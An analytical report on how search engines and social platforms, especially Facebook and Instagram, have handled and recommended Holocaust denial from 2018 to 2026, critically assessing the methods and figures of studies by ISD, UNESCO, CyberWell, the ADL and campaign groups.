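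The remaining option is to judge each page by its content. GPT-5.4, the best AI model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, found 69 per cent of the pages that supported a given narrative when they were translated into English, and 73 per cent of its flags were correct. Smaller models flagged too many pages because they counted discussion of a narrative as support. A search engine that relied on them could demote rebuttals along with denial. Human coders also mistook discussion for support. They disagreed on about a quarter of pages for broad questions, such as whether Western media censor important information, but on only 4 or 5 per cent for some concrete claims about the Ukrainian army. Software and reviewers may therefore be more reliable at spotting a page that blames the Ukrainian famine on the weather than at judging one that accepts the deaths but questions the word "genocide".

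## Facebook's recommendations of denial pages and the 2020 ban

Unlike a search engine, which can hide a denial page but not remove it from the web, Facebook hosts its users' posts. It can delete denial, leave it up, or leave it up but stop recommending it. Facebook left most denial up until it changed its rule in October 2020. A study published that August found that it was also recommending denial pages.

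### Facebook's policy before the ban

In a 2018 interview, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would not necessarily remove posts that denied the Holocaust, because he did not think deniers were "intentionally" getting it wrong. Fox News reports that after an outcry he called denial "deeply offensive" but said the best way to fight bad speech was with good speech. Joel Kaplan, who ran the company's global public policy, likewise wrote in a 2019 letter to the chairman of a US heritage commission that people should be able to say things on Facebook that were wrong, even offensive.

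Facebook treated denial as a factual error and removed it only when a post broke another rule. When the study appeared, the company said that it had to strike a balance and that it removed posts celebrating or justifying the Holocaust, according to Jewish News' *Facebook algorithms accused of ‘actively promoting’ Holocaust denial*. Only days earlier, it had banned claims that Jews control the world (Taipei Times, 2020), but it still allowed posts that simply denied the Holocaust.

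Zuckerberg's argument for countering bad speech with good speech works only if people who see denial also see rebuttals of it. On Facebook, that depends partly on what the company recommends.

### What Facebook suggested to followers of denial pages

Guhl and Davey (2020), in *Hosting the ‘Holohoax’*, looked for denial on four platforms by searching for "holohoax", a word deniers use for the Holocaust. They work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank that studies extremism. Their search covered public posts from 1 June 2018 to 22 July 2020 and found 415 on Facebook, across 283 pages and groups. Of the 50 posts they read, 41 were explicit denial and nine used the word to describe an antisemitic incident.

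They then kept the pages and groups that had used the word uncritically at least five times, and added others from their own monitoring and from research by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. This gave them 28 groups and 8 pages with a combined 366,068 followers (366,038 elsewhere in the study).

The Forward described all 36 as dedicated to Holocaust denial, but only eight were. Those eight averaged 1,801 followers each and together had about 4 per cent of the total. The other 28 mixed denial with other subjects and averaged 12,494 followers. Most were conspiracy, far-right or anti-Zionist communities, and the largest had 88,000 members. Many of those members may never have seen a denial post, and the total counts anyone who belonged to several groups more than once. Guhl and Davey instead conclude from the same numbers that denial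 had a much larger potential audience than its committed followers.

To study recommendations, the researchers liked and followed the pages and groups and recorded what Facebook suggested next. One of the larger denial pages claimed to defend "intellectual freedom". Next to it, Facebook suggested a page about the bombing of Dresden, a page devoted to David Irving, and publishers of denial books. Clicking through these suggestions led to more denial pages. Facebook also suggested pages about Oswald Mosley, who led the British Union of Fascists, and the Italian fascist philosopher Julius Evola. When the researchers searched Facebook for "holocaust", it suggested denial pages and groups.

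This shows that Facebook recommended denial pages, but not how often. Guhl and Davey do not say how many suggestions they recorded or what share were for denial pages. They also had no control account, such as one that followed museums and military history pages, so it is unclear how much the suggestions depended on following deniers first.

The result for "holocaust" would be the most worrying if every user saw it, because a student might search for that word. But Guhl and Davey do not say whether the search came from a new account or from one that already followed dozens of denial communities. The evidence against Zuckerberg's argument about good speech is stronger. Someone who followed a denial page received suggestions for more denial, and Guhl and Davey report no suggestions for a museum or a rebuttal.

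### The bans by YouTube, Facebook and Twitter

YouTube acted first, announcing in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* in June 2019 that it would remove videos denying "well-documented violent events", including the Holocaust. It expected full enforcement to take several months. Within days, YouTube had also applied the new policy to a teacher's videos, according to *Journalist, teacher get caught up in YouTube's struggles with hate speech* (Youn, 2019).

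On 12 October 2020, Facebook announced that it would prohibit any content that "denies or distorts the Holocaust". In *Removing Holocaust Denial Content* (Bickert, 2020), Monika Bickert, its head of content policy, attributed the decision to rising antisemitism and widespread ignorance about the Holocaust. In a recent survey, almost a quarter of American adults under 40 had said that the Holocaust was a myth or exaggerated, or that they weren't sure. Bickert did not mention the ISD study or Facebook's recommendations. Survivors had also pressed the company with a series of video appeals to Zuckerberg, the 75th of which appeared the day before the ban, according to PBS.

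Two days later Twitter said it would also remove denial, although its written policy did not mention denial. A spokeswoman told Wagner (2020) that the company interpreted its existing rule on hateful conduct as prohibiting it.

Facebook began removing denial posts at once, but Jewish Insider (2020) reported later that month that it was still training its moderators. In January 2021 it began directing people who searched for Holocaust terms in 12 languages to AboutHolocaust.org, an educational site run by the World Jewish Congress and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. These people see a link to accurate information even when moderators have missed a post denying the Holocaust.

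### Whether a falling word count shows success

Guhl and Davey recommended that Facebook learn from YouTube and Reddit. Reddit can quarantine a subreddit (a discussion community on the site) that promotes hoaxes, which keeps people from coming across it by accident. Its policy gives the Holocaust as an example of something not open to serious debate.

| Platform | Uses of "holohoax" | Trend, June 2018 to July 2020 | What the researchers found on closer reading |
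|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 415 | Steady, with peaks | 41 of 50 sampled posts denied the Holocaust |
| Twitter | about 19,000 | Steady, with peaks | 14 of the 20 most retweeted posts were denial |
| Reddit | 2,300 | Steady | 12 of 50 sampled posts were denial that users had upvoted and not challenged |
| YouTube | over 9,500 | Sharp fall around spring 2019 | Playlists of denial videos survived, but the explicit denial videos had gone |

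The totals are not comparable, since the Facebook figure covers only public pages and groups and the YouTube figure includes comments, so the trends are more useful. Guhl and Davey credit YouTube's ban for the fall there, but they date the fall to "around spring 2019" and the ban came in June. YouTube had already begun to limit recommendations of borderline videos in the United States that January. It had also restricted supremacist videos since 2017, which it says cut their views by 80 per cent on average. Some of the fall may therefore have come from demotion rather than deletion. Use of the word held steady on the other three platforms at that time, so something specific to YouTube probably caused the fall.

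Reddit's steady count is misleading in the other direction. In a random sample of 50 posts, four were in private or banned subreddits. Of the remaining 46, all but three clearly denied the Holocaust, but 17 no longer existed, nine had no more upvotes than downvotes, and 14 had drawn objections from other users. People used the word as often as before, but much of what they wrote was hard to find or had been challenged. The study has no comparable sample from before Reddit's policy, so it cannot show how much of this the policy caused.

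A count of one word can also fall because people change their vocabulary. Suppose 100 posts a month use "holohoax", and after a ban the platform deletes 40 while the writers of the other 60 switch to a different spelling. The count would drop to zero, but denial would drop by only 40 per cent.

Something like this seems to have happened at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Research commissioned for the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) found that use of the term "Holohoax" and of the title of a neo-Nazi film declined markedly after October 2020. But users had begun to replace vowels with symbols and to imply denial through memes and cartoons. Searches for neutral terms returned credible results, while searches for more loaded terms still led to denial. The improvement is therefore greater for a student who searches for "Holocaust" than for somebody who already knows the deniers'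 vocabulary. Neither study measured the ban's whole effect, which would have required reading random samples of posts about the Holocaust from before and after it.

### How many Holocaust posts denied or distorted it in 2021

UNESCO and the United Nations' *History under attack* (2022) comes closer, because its researchers judged posts by content. A team from the Oxford Internet Institute used a long list of keywords to collect public posts in English, French, German and Spanish in June and July 2021. They read 3,848 items. Of the 1,028 that concerned the Holocaust, 16.4 per cent denied or distorted it. The largest category, which the report calls "equating", is inappropriate comparisons, such as likening pandemic restrictions to Nazi persecution.

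| Platform | Denied or distorted | Denied | Equated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 49% | 33.7% | 7.7% |
| Twitter | 19% | 1.6% | 16% |
| TikTok | 17% | under 1% | 13% |
| Facebook | 8% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Instagram | 3% | none found | 2.6% |

The report gives 19 per cent for Twitter in both its findings and its chart, and the University of Oxford gives the same figure. Some secondary accounts give 15 per cent, including Paul Salmons Associates' *History under attack*, a summary on the website of one of the report's drafters.

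Outright denial was rare everywhere except Telegram, a messaging app that had no rule against it. UNESCO and the United Nations see this as evidence that moderation works, and one would expect denial to be rare on Facebook after its ban. But the sampling exaggerates the contrast. On Telegram, the team searched for groups with a keyword in their title or description, and some of those keywords were deniers' slogans, so it was bound to find groups devoted to denial. On Facebook, it could search only large public pages and groups, where denial is probably less common than in small or private ones.

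The overall sample was not random either, because the team aimed for a balance between general terms, such as "Auschwitz", and terms linked to antisemitism or denial. The percentages therefore do not measure prevalence across each platform, although news reports often present them that way. They are also based on few posts. The published fractions imply about 104 Holocaust posts from Telegram and about 190 from Facebook, so Facebook's 0.5 per cent represents a single post.

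Nobody made the same measurement before the ban, so the Facebook figure cannot show a decline. Some denial may also have moved elsewhere. UNESCO and the United Nations found that people used disguised posts on the larger platforms to direct readers to more explicit material on Telegram.

### A post that survived six reports

The research on Meta's platforms was part of an Oversight Board case about one Instagram post. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. On 8 September 2020, a user with about 10,000 followers posted a picture of Squidward, from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The "facts" were that six million Jews could not have died, that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war, and that wartime leaders had left the Holocaust out of their memoirs.

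Users reported the post six times, four times before Meta's ban and twice after it. Automated systems handled four of the reports, either clearing the post or closing the report. Human reviewers examined the other two and left the post up both times, first in October 2020, days before the ban, and again in May 2023. The user who made the last report appealed, and software closed the appeal under a policy Meta had introduced to reduce moderators' work during the pandemic. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case. In January 2024 the Board ruled that Meta had been wrong to leave it up. A minority of members thought Meta had not met the conditions for banning denial at all.

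One post cannot show how often Meta makes such mistakes. When the Board asked how well Meta's systems removed Holocaust denial, the company had no data, because reviewers labelled such posts only as "hate speech". The Board recommended that Meta keep more detailed records, including of permitted posts it removed by mistake. In *Holocaust Denial Post*, updated in March 2024, Meta agreed to analyse its accuracy in selected markets and give the results to the Board. It kept a single label for denial and other harmful stereotypes, arguing that this made its software more accurate.

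Meta had also narrowed the rule in November 2022 by deleting the word "distorting", leaving only "Holocaust denial". Its definition of denial still covers posts that minimise the number of victims or cast doubt on the methods of killing. It does not obviously cover a comparison between a vaccine mandate and Auschwitz, and comparisons of that kind made up most of what the Oxford team found on Facebook in 2021.

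### Removal rates and what users see

Platforms publish little about denial, so the most recent figures come from organisations that report posts and check whether platforms remove them. CyberWell, an Israeli non-profit, monitors antisemitism in English and Arabic. According to CyberWell (2025), TikTok removed 92 per cent of the Holocaust denial that CyberWell reported from 2024, Meta 79 per cent, X 68 per cent and YouTube 31 per cent. Meta kept its ban on denial when it relaxed other rules in January 2025.

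These rates look like a great improvement for Meta. CyberWell's *Holocaust Denial and Distortion on Social Media Yom HaShoah 2023* (2023) had found that Facebook removed only 11 per cent of such posts in English and 4 per cent in Arabic. Removal probably did improve, but the exact rates are less reliable. CyberWell's 2025 statement puts Meta's rate at 70 per cent in English and 79 per cent in Arabic, which fits an overall rate of 79 per cent only if almost all the posts were in Arabic. Ynetnews gives an overall rate of 74.8 per cent, which is easier to reconcile with the rates for the two languages. The whole study covered 326 posts. TikTok's rate of 92.31 per cent equals 12 out of 13, and YouTube's rate of 30.77 per cent equals 4 out of 13, so both could be based on as few as 13 posts each.

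CyberWell also sends its reports through special channels for trusted partners, and warns that ordinary users may have less success. ADL avoided this problem in January 2021 by reporting denial from unofficial accounts, as the users who complained about the Squidward post did.

Even a perfect removal rate would be a poor measure of exposure. It excludes posts that nobody reported, and it counts a post removed after ten minutes the same as one removed after ten weeks. Suppose one platform deletes nine out of ten reported posts, but only after each has had 100,000 views, while another deletes three out of ten but keeps them all out of recommendations, so that each gets 200 views. Posts on the first platform would get 500 times as many views, even though its removal rate is three times as high.

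The contrast also appears in real cases. The Squidward post stayed up for about three years despite six reports, yet it had fewer than 500 views. In a 2026 CyberWell sample of 307 antisemitic posts made with AI, platforms eventually removed 63.5 per cent, but the posts had drawn 30 million views, according to PPC Land. YouTube had the lowest removal rate in CyberWell's 2025 figures, but the Swiss audit of 2022 found almost no denial among its recommended videos. The years and samples differ, but both results could be true if YouTube is slow to delete denial and seldom recommends it.

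## Instagram's recommendations in 2026

Meta, which owns Instagram, still banned Holocaust denial in 2026, but it had largely stopped using software to look for hateful posts. That year, three campaign groups and a reporter tested how Instagram handled antisemitic material. They found a great deal of it, including some denial, but none of them counted denial separately.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

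In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would limit its automated filters to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and rely on users to report less severe violations. Meta also began to replace its professional fact-checkers with notes written by users. Zuckerberg accepted that the company would "catch less bad stuff" in exchange for removing fewer harmless posts by mistake. Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026) adds that Meta stopped demoting posts that its systems had flagged only as possible violations. Such posts are now ranked like any others until somebody reports them and Meta agrees to remove them.

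The written rules on antisemitism changed much less. Meta deleted some prohibitions, such as the one on saying "I hate" a protected group, but its *Hateful Conduct* policy still puts Holocaust denial in Tier 1, the more serious of its two categories, along with claims that Jews control financial, political or media institutions. Most of the conspiracy theories found in the 2026 tests were therefore still against the rules and spread because of weak enforcement.

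Meta removed far fewer hateful posts after the change. At a hearing of Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, counsel showed that Facebook had removed 5.8 million items in the last quarter of 2024 and acted on 1.2 million between July and September 2025, a fall of 79 per cent. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, when the commissioner asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation, Good replied, "I truly don't know." Fewer removals could mean that Meta missed more hate, made fewer mistakes or had narrower rules to enforce, and the total does not show which.

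Meta's main defence is that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms has stayed the same since 2025, as it told Dupré (2026) in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*. Meta calculates this figure as a share of views across all users, which can hide a serious problem for a few of them. If one user in 1,000 had a feed in which 20 per cent of views were hateful, and nobody else saw any hate, the average would be only 0.02 per cent. On a platform with a billion users, one in 1,000 would be a million people. The figure also depends on what Meta counts as a violation, and it does not show Holocaust denial separately.

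### Whether user reports work

Between 14 January and 17 February 2026, the ADL anonymously reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram and waited two weeks for each result. The accounts and posts belonged to followers of the white supremacist Nick Fuentes, supporters of terrorist organisations, and sellers of merchandise with Nazi symbols. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, leaving 93 per cent of the items up, according to the ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub*. For 20 of the accounts, Instagram replied that it could not review the report because its staff were concentrating on the most severe cases.

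On 30 March the ADL sent the same items directly to Meta. Bandler reports in *ADL says that Instagram removed just 7% of extremist content it reported* that a company spokesman said more than two-thirds of them were gone before the report came out in April, and that some had not broken the rules. This supports the ADL's complaint about ordinary reports, although Meta meant it as a rebuttal. If most of the items deserved removal, Instagram should have removed them when an anonymous user reported them weeks earlier.

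The 93 per cent figure does not show that Instagram got worse after January 2025. When Meta announced its changes, the ADL noted that Facebook and Instagram had acted on none of the antisemitic content in its most recent test of reports from ordinary users. The 2026 test covered accounts that the ADL had picked out as extremist, so it is weak evidence about antisemitic posts in general. It did not measure recommendations, but the report describes how extremists increase their reach by publishing a video jointly from several accounts, which puts it in front of the followers of each. The ADL found 105 accounts linked to Fuentes's movement, with a combined 1.4 million followers, although Instagram has banned Fuentes himself.

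### From fitness videos to Hitler's speeches

The Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, made the year's first attempt to document Instagram's recommendations. From 19 to 22 March, its researchers logged 100 antisemitic posts that Instagram had suggested to them. *Engineered Exposure* (2026), the group's report, says that these posts had 5.3 million likes and 3.8 million shares, and estimates that they reached 150 to 280 million users. It describes this as exposure within a very short time, but posts collect likes from the day they go up, so the totals may have taken months to build.

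The log shows that Instagram recommended posts that Meta's rules forbid, but not how often, because the report does not give the total number of posts the researchers saw. The antisemitic share would be 5 per cent if they saw 2,000 posts and 1 per cent if they saw 10,000. The report also does not describe the accounts or their viewing history. The group began logging because it had already noticed such recommendations, so its accounts may not have been typical.

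The group's next test had a clearer design. For Marks (2026), in *Algorithmic Escalation*, researchers opened two new accounts in May. One followed popular creators of wellness videos and the other followed fitness and self-improvement creators. The researchers used each account for 45 minutes on each of three days. They engaged only with ordinary videos, which they called Level 0, and graded the others by content:

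- *Level 1*: distrust of institutions, such as claims that schools fail children
- *Level 2*: conspiracy theories about medicine, food or surveillance
- *Level 3*: "coded" antisemitism, such as theories about the Rothschild banking family
- *Level 4*: explicit antisemitism, including translated speeches by Hitler

| | Wellness account | Fitness account |
|---|---|---|
| Videos recorded over three days | 59 | 71 |
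| Level 3 or 4 | 19 (32.2%) | 17 (24%) |
| Videos recorded on day three | about 29 | 50 |
| Level 4 on day three | 9 | about 9 |

The wellness account received a Level 3 video in its first session. The fitness account received all 17 of its Level 3 and 4 videos on the third day. Marks identifies corruption in the food industry and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein as two subjects that often came between ordinary videos and antisemitic ones. Discussion of the food industry begins with reasonable complaints about processed food and moves on to claims that a secret group deliberately poisons people. Epstein's real crimes gave credibility to invented stories about a Jewish conspiracy.

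The percentages are much less certain than this sequence. Marks writes that on the third day nearly a third of the content recommended to the wellness account was explicit antisemitism, but the figure is a share of the videos that the researchers recorded. They recorded nothing from the fitness account's first session, although Instagram must have shown it videos during those 45 minutes. If Instagram showed the account a new video every 20 seconds on the third day, it showed 135 videos, not 50. The 17 antisemitic videos would then be 13 per cent of the total rather than 34 per cent, which would still be a lot for someone who had asked for fitness advice.

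The result also depends on how the videos were graded. Level 3 includes claims that COVID was a hoax or that the American government carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a video can be graded level 3 without mentioning Jews. On the third day, about half of the fitness account's 17 videos were at that level. Marks's report doesn't include a measure of how often two coders agreed, but it links to an archive of the recorded videos, so other researchers can grade them again.

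Two accounts are also too few to show that following wellness or fitness content led to these recommendations. The test had no comparison account, such as one following cooks or football clubs, which might have received the same videos. Marks treats the overlap between the two feeds as a sign of a deeper fault in Instagram's system, but it could equally mean that a few popular videos were reaching almost everyone that week, or that the two accounts shared a location or network.

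### Searching for "synagogue"

In October, a researcher at the Nexus Project, an American group that studies antisemitism, opened an account that followed only Instagram's official account, then searched for "synagogue". The top result, an AI-made video with more than a million views, appeared to show Jews welcoming the Antichrist. The researcher watched some of the suggested videos, and within an hour Instagram had recommended 15 more. Fourteen were antisemitic, including nine from verified accounts, according to The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says*.

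In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026), Maggie Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the technology site Futurism, describes searching for "synagogue", "rabbi", "Judaism" and "Jewish people" on a new account. The first results were mixed, with a travel video about beautiful synagogues among the conspiracy theories. She tapped on some of the hateful posts and looked through the accounts behind them, but did not like or follow anything. Antisemitic posts appeared in her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When she repeated the searches, the results were almost all bigoted or conspiratorial.

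Dupré's experience suggests that Instagram's search responds to what a user has just looked at. In contrast, audits of YouTube search found that watching conspiracy videos first made no significant difference to the amount of misinformation in the results. Dupré did not publish counts or repeat the searches on a second account without opening any posts, so some of the change may have been random.

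The search results a researcher sees on a new account, before watching anything, are better evidence against Instagram than the feeds that follow, because the researcher has not yet shown any interest in hatred. Synagogues, museums and tourists all post videos that match the search term "synagogue", so it is not a data void like a denier's slogan. Instagram still put an antisemitic fabrication first for the Nexus researcher. In an earlier check from a different account, Dupré also found an AI-made video of Jewish men celebrating a satanic figure among the first results.

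### How much of it was Holocaust denial

Most of the posts described in these tests claim that Jews control banks, governments or the media, although headlines about the tests can give the impression that Instagram was full of Holocaust denial.

| Test | Main result | Denial or distortion in the published findings |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, January–February | 19 of 253 reported items removed | One reel with a number that deniers use as a code |
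| Combat Antisemitism Movement, March | 100 recommended posts logged | One of 11 examples, which blames Jews for the Holocaust |
| Marks, May | 19 of 59 and 17 of 71 recorded videos antisemitic | "Holocaust rehabilitation narratives" at Level 4, without a count |
| Nexus Project, October | 14 of 15 recommended videos antisemitic | None among the videos described from the test |
| Dupré, November | No counts | Praise for Hitler and for Nazi book burning, but no clear denial |

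The example from March claimed that Jews caused Jewish deaths in the Holocaust to help create Israel. Under IHRA's definition, this is distortion because it blames Jews for their own genocide. Dupré saw posts praising Hitler, which IHRA classifies separately from denial.

The ADL's example is a reel of Fuentes talking about Jewish conspiracies. It is denial because it prominently displays the number 271,000, which deniers use in place of the six million Jews who were murdered. By 20 February the reel had at least a million views and more than 140,000 likes. A search for the word "Holocaust" would not find it, and a viewer or reviewer who did not know the code would not recognize the number as denial.

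Other evidence confirms that outright denial was on Instagram and could be popular. In October 2026, a *Telegraph* investigation found a post with almost 80,000 likes whose caption suggested that the Nazis could not plausibly have built gas chambers (Cregor, 2026, *Instagram accused of ‘pushing pure Nazism’ as Holocaust denial spreads*). In April, Aryeh Tuchman of the Nexus Project had found several examples of denial on Meta's platforms in only 90 seconds (Tuchman, 2026, *Is Meta Hallucinating Its Holocaust Denial Ban?*). These findings show that Meta missed posts that broke its ban on Holocaust denial, but not how many people saw denial because Instagram recommended it.

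### AI-made rabbis

Some of the most popular antisemitic accounts featured AI-generated rabbis. By March 2026 the Combat Antisemitism Movement had identified 12 such accounts on Instagram, with a combined 2.1 million followers. "Rabbi Goldman" had 1.4 million followers, and some of his videos had more than five million views. In one video, he wore a tuxedo in what looked like a private jet and claimed that Jews use empty jets to avoid tax.

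The fake rabbi's creators may have been more interested in money than in propaganda. According to Jewish Insider's *New report highlights fake AI rabbis spreading antisemitism on Instagram*, users had attached a note to the video warning that the rabbi was AI-generated and that scammers in southern India were using him to sell a fake $9 guide to getting rich. The note does not prove who ran the account, but the scheme makes commercial sense because a stereotype about rich Jews helps to sell advice on getting rich. The rabbi also seems to confirm the stereotype as an insider, which an anonymous account could not do.

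Israel365 News' *Meta Deletes Fake “Rabbi” AI Account After Reaching 1.4 Million* (2026) reports that Meta had removed the account by early April, days after the group published its findings. Removing one character does little if a new one is easy to make. In May the Combat Antisemitism Movement reported 49 fake rabbis on TikTok with more than 950,000 followers, according to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Report exposes network of AI-generated rabbis spreading antisemitic propaganda on TikTok* (2026).

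The AI-made rabbis mostly repeated old stereotypes about Jews and money and did not deny the Holocaust. They were part of a wider increase in AI-made antisemitism. In CyberWell's *AI Generated Antisemitism* (2026), 98.4 per cent of the posts dated from June 2025 or later, and 79.2 per cent were on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube. The dates probably reflect a real rise, since video generators improved quickly in that period, but platforms had also had more time to delete the older posts.

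### Views as evidence of amplification

The Combat Antisemitism Movement's July study is the only one of the year's Instagram tests with a built-in comparison. It covered five accounts that repost short clips from popular livestreamers. The researchers classified 1,960 videos with more than 5,000 views each and found that 92, or 4.7 per cent, were antisemitic. Lempkowicz (2026) reports in *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral* that among the 15 most-viewed videos on each account, 24 of 75, or 32 per cent, were antisemitic.

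The headline's factor of nearly seven comes from dividing 32 by 4.7, which compares the top videos with all the videos in the sample. If all 75 top videos were in the sample, 26 per cent of the antisemitic videos reached an account's top 15, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others, a factor of almost ten.

However, combining the accounts can exaggerate the difference. Suppose one account posted 100 videos, half of them antisemitic, and the other four posted 1,860 videos, none of them antisemitic. Antisemitic videos would make up 2.6 per cent of the total. Even if they were no more popular than the rest, they would fill about half of the first account's top 15, which is 10 per cent of the 75 top places across all five accounts. Their share of the top places would be about four times their share of all videos, purely because the researchers combined the accounts. Reporting figures for each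 account separately would avoid this distortion.

A high view count also has several possible causes. Instagram may have recommended the clip widely, viewers may have sent it to their friends, or the livestreamer may have been in the news. The cause is similarly uncertain in an earlier finding from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. JNS's *Instagram algorithm promoted accounts selling extremist merchandise* reports that the Center found views of "hate merch" posts from 11 accounts rose nearly fourfold after Meta relaxed its moderation. If the researchers chose those accounts because they had become successful, their views would have risen under any policy.

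### Whether copying a link trains the feed

Marks's researchers did not like, follow, comment on, share or save anything above Level 0. They only recorded the link, so that their own behaviour would not affect the recommendations. But Instagram also uses smaller actions as signals. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists how long a user spends on a post, how often the user has tapped the reshare button in the past 28 days, and whether the user opens the menu for sharing a post and picks someone to send it to.

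In the app, people usually copy a link from that same menu. Copying a link may not count towards the signal that Meta describes, because that signal involves choosing a recipient, but the time spent on the video almost certainly does count. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, which describes how Instagram picks the next short video, includes a prediction of whether the user will watch for less than three seconds. A bored viewer might skip a video within two seconds, whereas a researcher who has to recognise the antisemitism and copy the link could easily spend 15 seconds on it, and the system would treat that as interest.

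Researchers could avoid this problem by recording the screen while they scroll at a fixed pace and finding the links afterwards. They could also run pairs of accounts, pausing on antisemitic videos with one and equally often on harmless videos with the other. If only the first account's feed fills with hateful videos, pausing on antisemitic videos is the cause.

The two tests that began with a search for "synagogue" sent Instagram stronger signals. Dupré tapped on hateful posts, and Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* uses the number of short videos someone has opened in full screen to predict what they will open next. The Nexus researcher spent much of the hour watching antisemitic videos. These tests therefore show how Instagram responds to a brief interest in antisemitism, not what it shows people who have none. The result is still worrying, because a teenager who opens a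 shocking video out of curiosity sends the same signals as a committed antisemite.

### Meta's objection and the missing data

Meta told Dupré that opening a new account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". The objection has some force, because years of activity on an account give Instagram thousands of signals, and one strange search probably changes little. On a new account, that search is nearly all the data the system has. But every user starts with a new account, and many of them are teenagers. The objection is also weaker against the May test, whose accounts followed popular wellness and fitness creators, as many real people do.

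Each group also had reasons to look for antisemitism and decided for itself what to count. The Nexus Project and the Combat Antisemitism Movement disagree about when criticism of Israel becomes antisemitic, but both found the same kinds of conspiracy theory, which makes it more likely that the problem is real. Their agreement does not show how many people it affects.

Only Meta has the records to answer that. Discussing Meta's enforcement in NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*, Yaël Eisenstat of Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at the university, said that nobody outside the companies knows how much harmful content their software or user reports catch without a legal or economic reason for them to be transparent. The ADL has asked Meta to bring back CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track public posts, or to build something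 similar for approved experts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram. At least once a year, these platforms must assess whether their services create serious risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and how their recommendation systems contribute. They must reduce those risks, for instance by changing the ranking, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Where national law makes Holocaust denial a crime, as in Germany, these duties cover its spread through recommendations, but the Act does not require a platform to keep every such post out of every feed.

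Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Those who meet certain conditions can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. To get internal data, researchers have to apply to a national regulator, which for Meta is Ireland's. The regulator checks the researcher's independence, the purpose of the study and the protection of personal data before ordering the platform to provide the data. This route opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Five days earlier, the European Commission had announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to get public data. Meta denied breaking the law.

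All the 2026 Instagram tests relied on what the researchers could see in the app. A team with internal data could take a random sample of recommended views, label the posts and calculate what share contained denial. It could then compare new accounts with old ones to test Meta's objection directly. The labelling would take a lot of work, because Meta does not label denial separately.

### Whether reordering a feed changes attitudes

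None of the tests measured what anyone believed, so they cannot confirm campaigners' claim that Instagram's recommendations are radicalising young people. The best evidence on whether recommendations change beliefs comes from experiments on X about American politics, in which researchers randomly assigned people to different feeds.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 presidential campaign. The volunteers installed a browser extension that used an AI model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic principles. For ten days, the extension moved such posts down in some participants' X feeds and up in others'. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on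 a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The change was small, but it took only ten days and did not require X's cooperation.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking in a longer experiment, which assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on several questions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking was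 turned off.

This may help explain an earlier result from Instagram. During the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. Those users had already spent years with ranked feeds, which had influenced whom they chose to follow. If recommendations work partly by changing whom people follow, a denier's existing followers would still see the account's posts after Meta stopped recommending it.

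Neither experiment on X tested beliefs about the Holocaust. Feelings about a political party may shift more easily than belief in a well-documented event, although a teenager who knows little about the Holocaust may have no firm belief to begin with. Showing people more denial to test this would be unethical. Researchers could instead move such posts down in the feeds of a random group of users who already see them, using the method Piccardi and colleagues used for some of their volunteers.

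## Holocaust education removed by mistake, and why suppression matters

The 2026 tests of Instagram looked for hateful posts that Meta had failed to remove. Platforms also make the opposite mistake, called a false positive, when they remove posts that their rules allow. Since at least 2018, they have mistakenly removed posts about the Holocaust by museums, teachers and journalists.

### Removals from 2018 to 2026

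In August 2018 the Anne Frank Center for Mutual Respect, an educational group in New York, shared an article on Facebook about the need for Holocaust education, with a photograph of starving children in Auschwitz. Facebook deleted the post. In a tweet on 29 August, reproduced by Business Insider India, the Center complained that Facebook had given it no reason and still allowed pages denying the Holocaust. Spiro (2018), in *Facebook pulls Auschwitz photo for nudity*, reports that Facebook restored the post about six hours later and apologised. The company said it banned nude images of children but knew that this one had historical significance.

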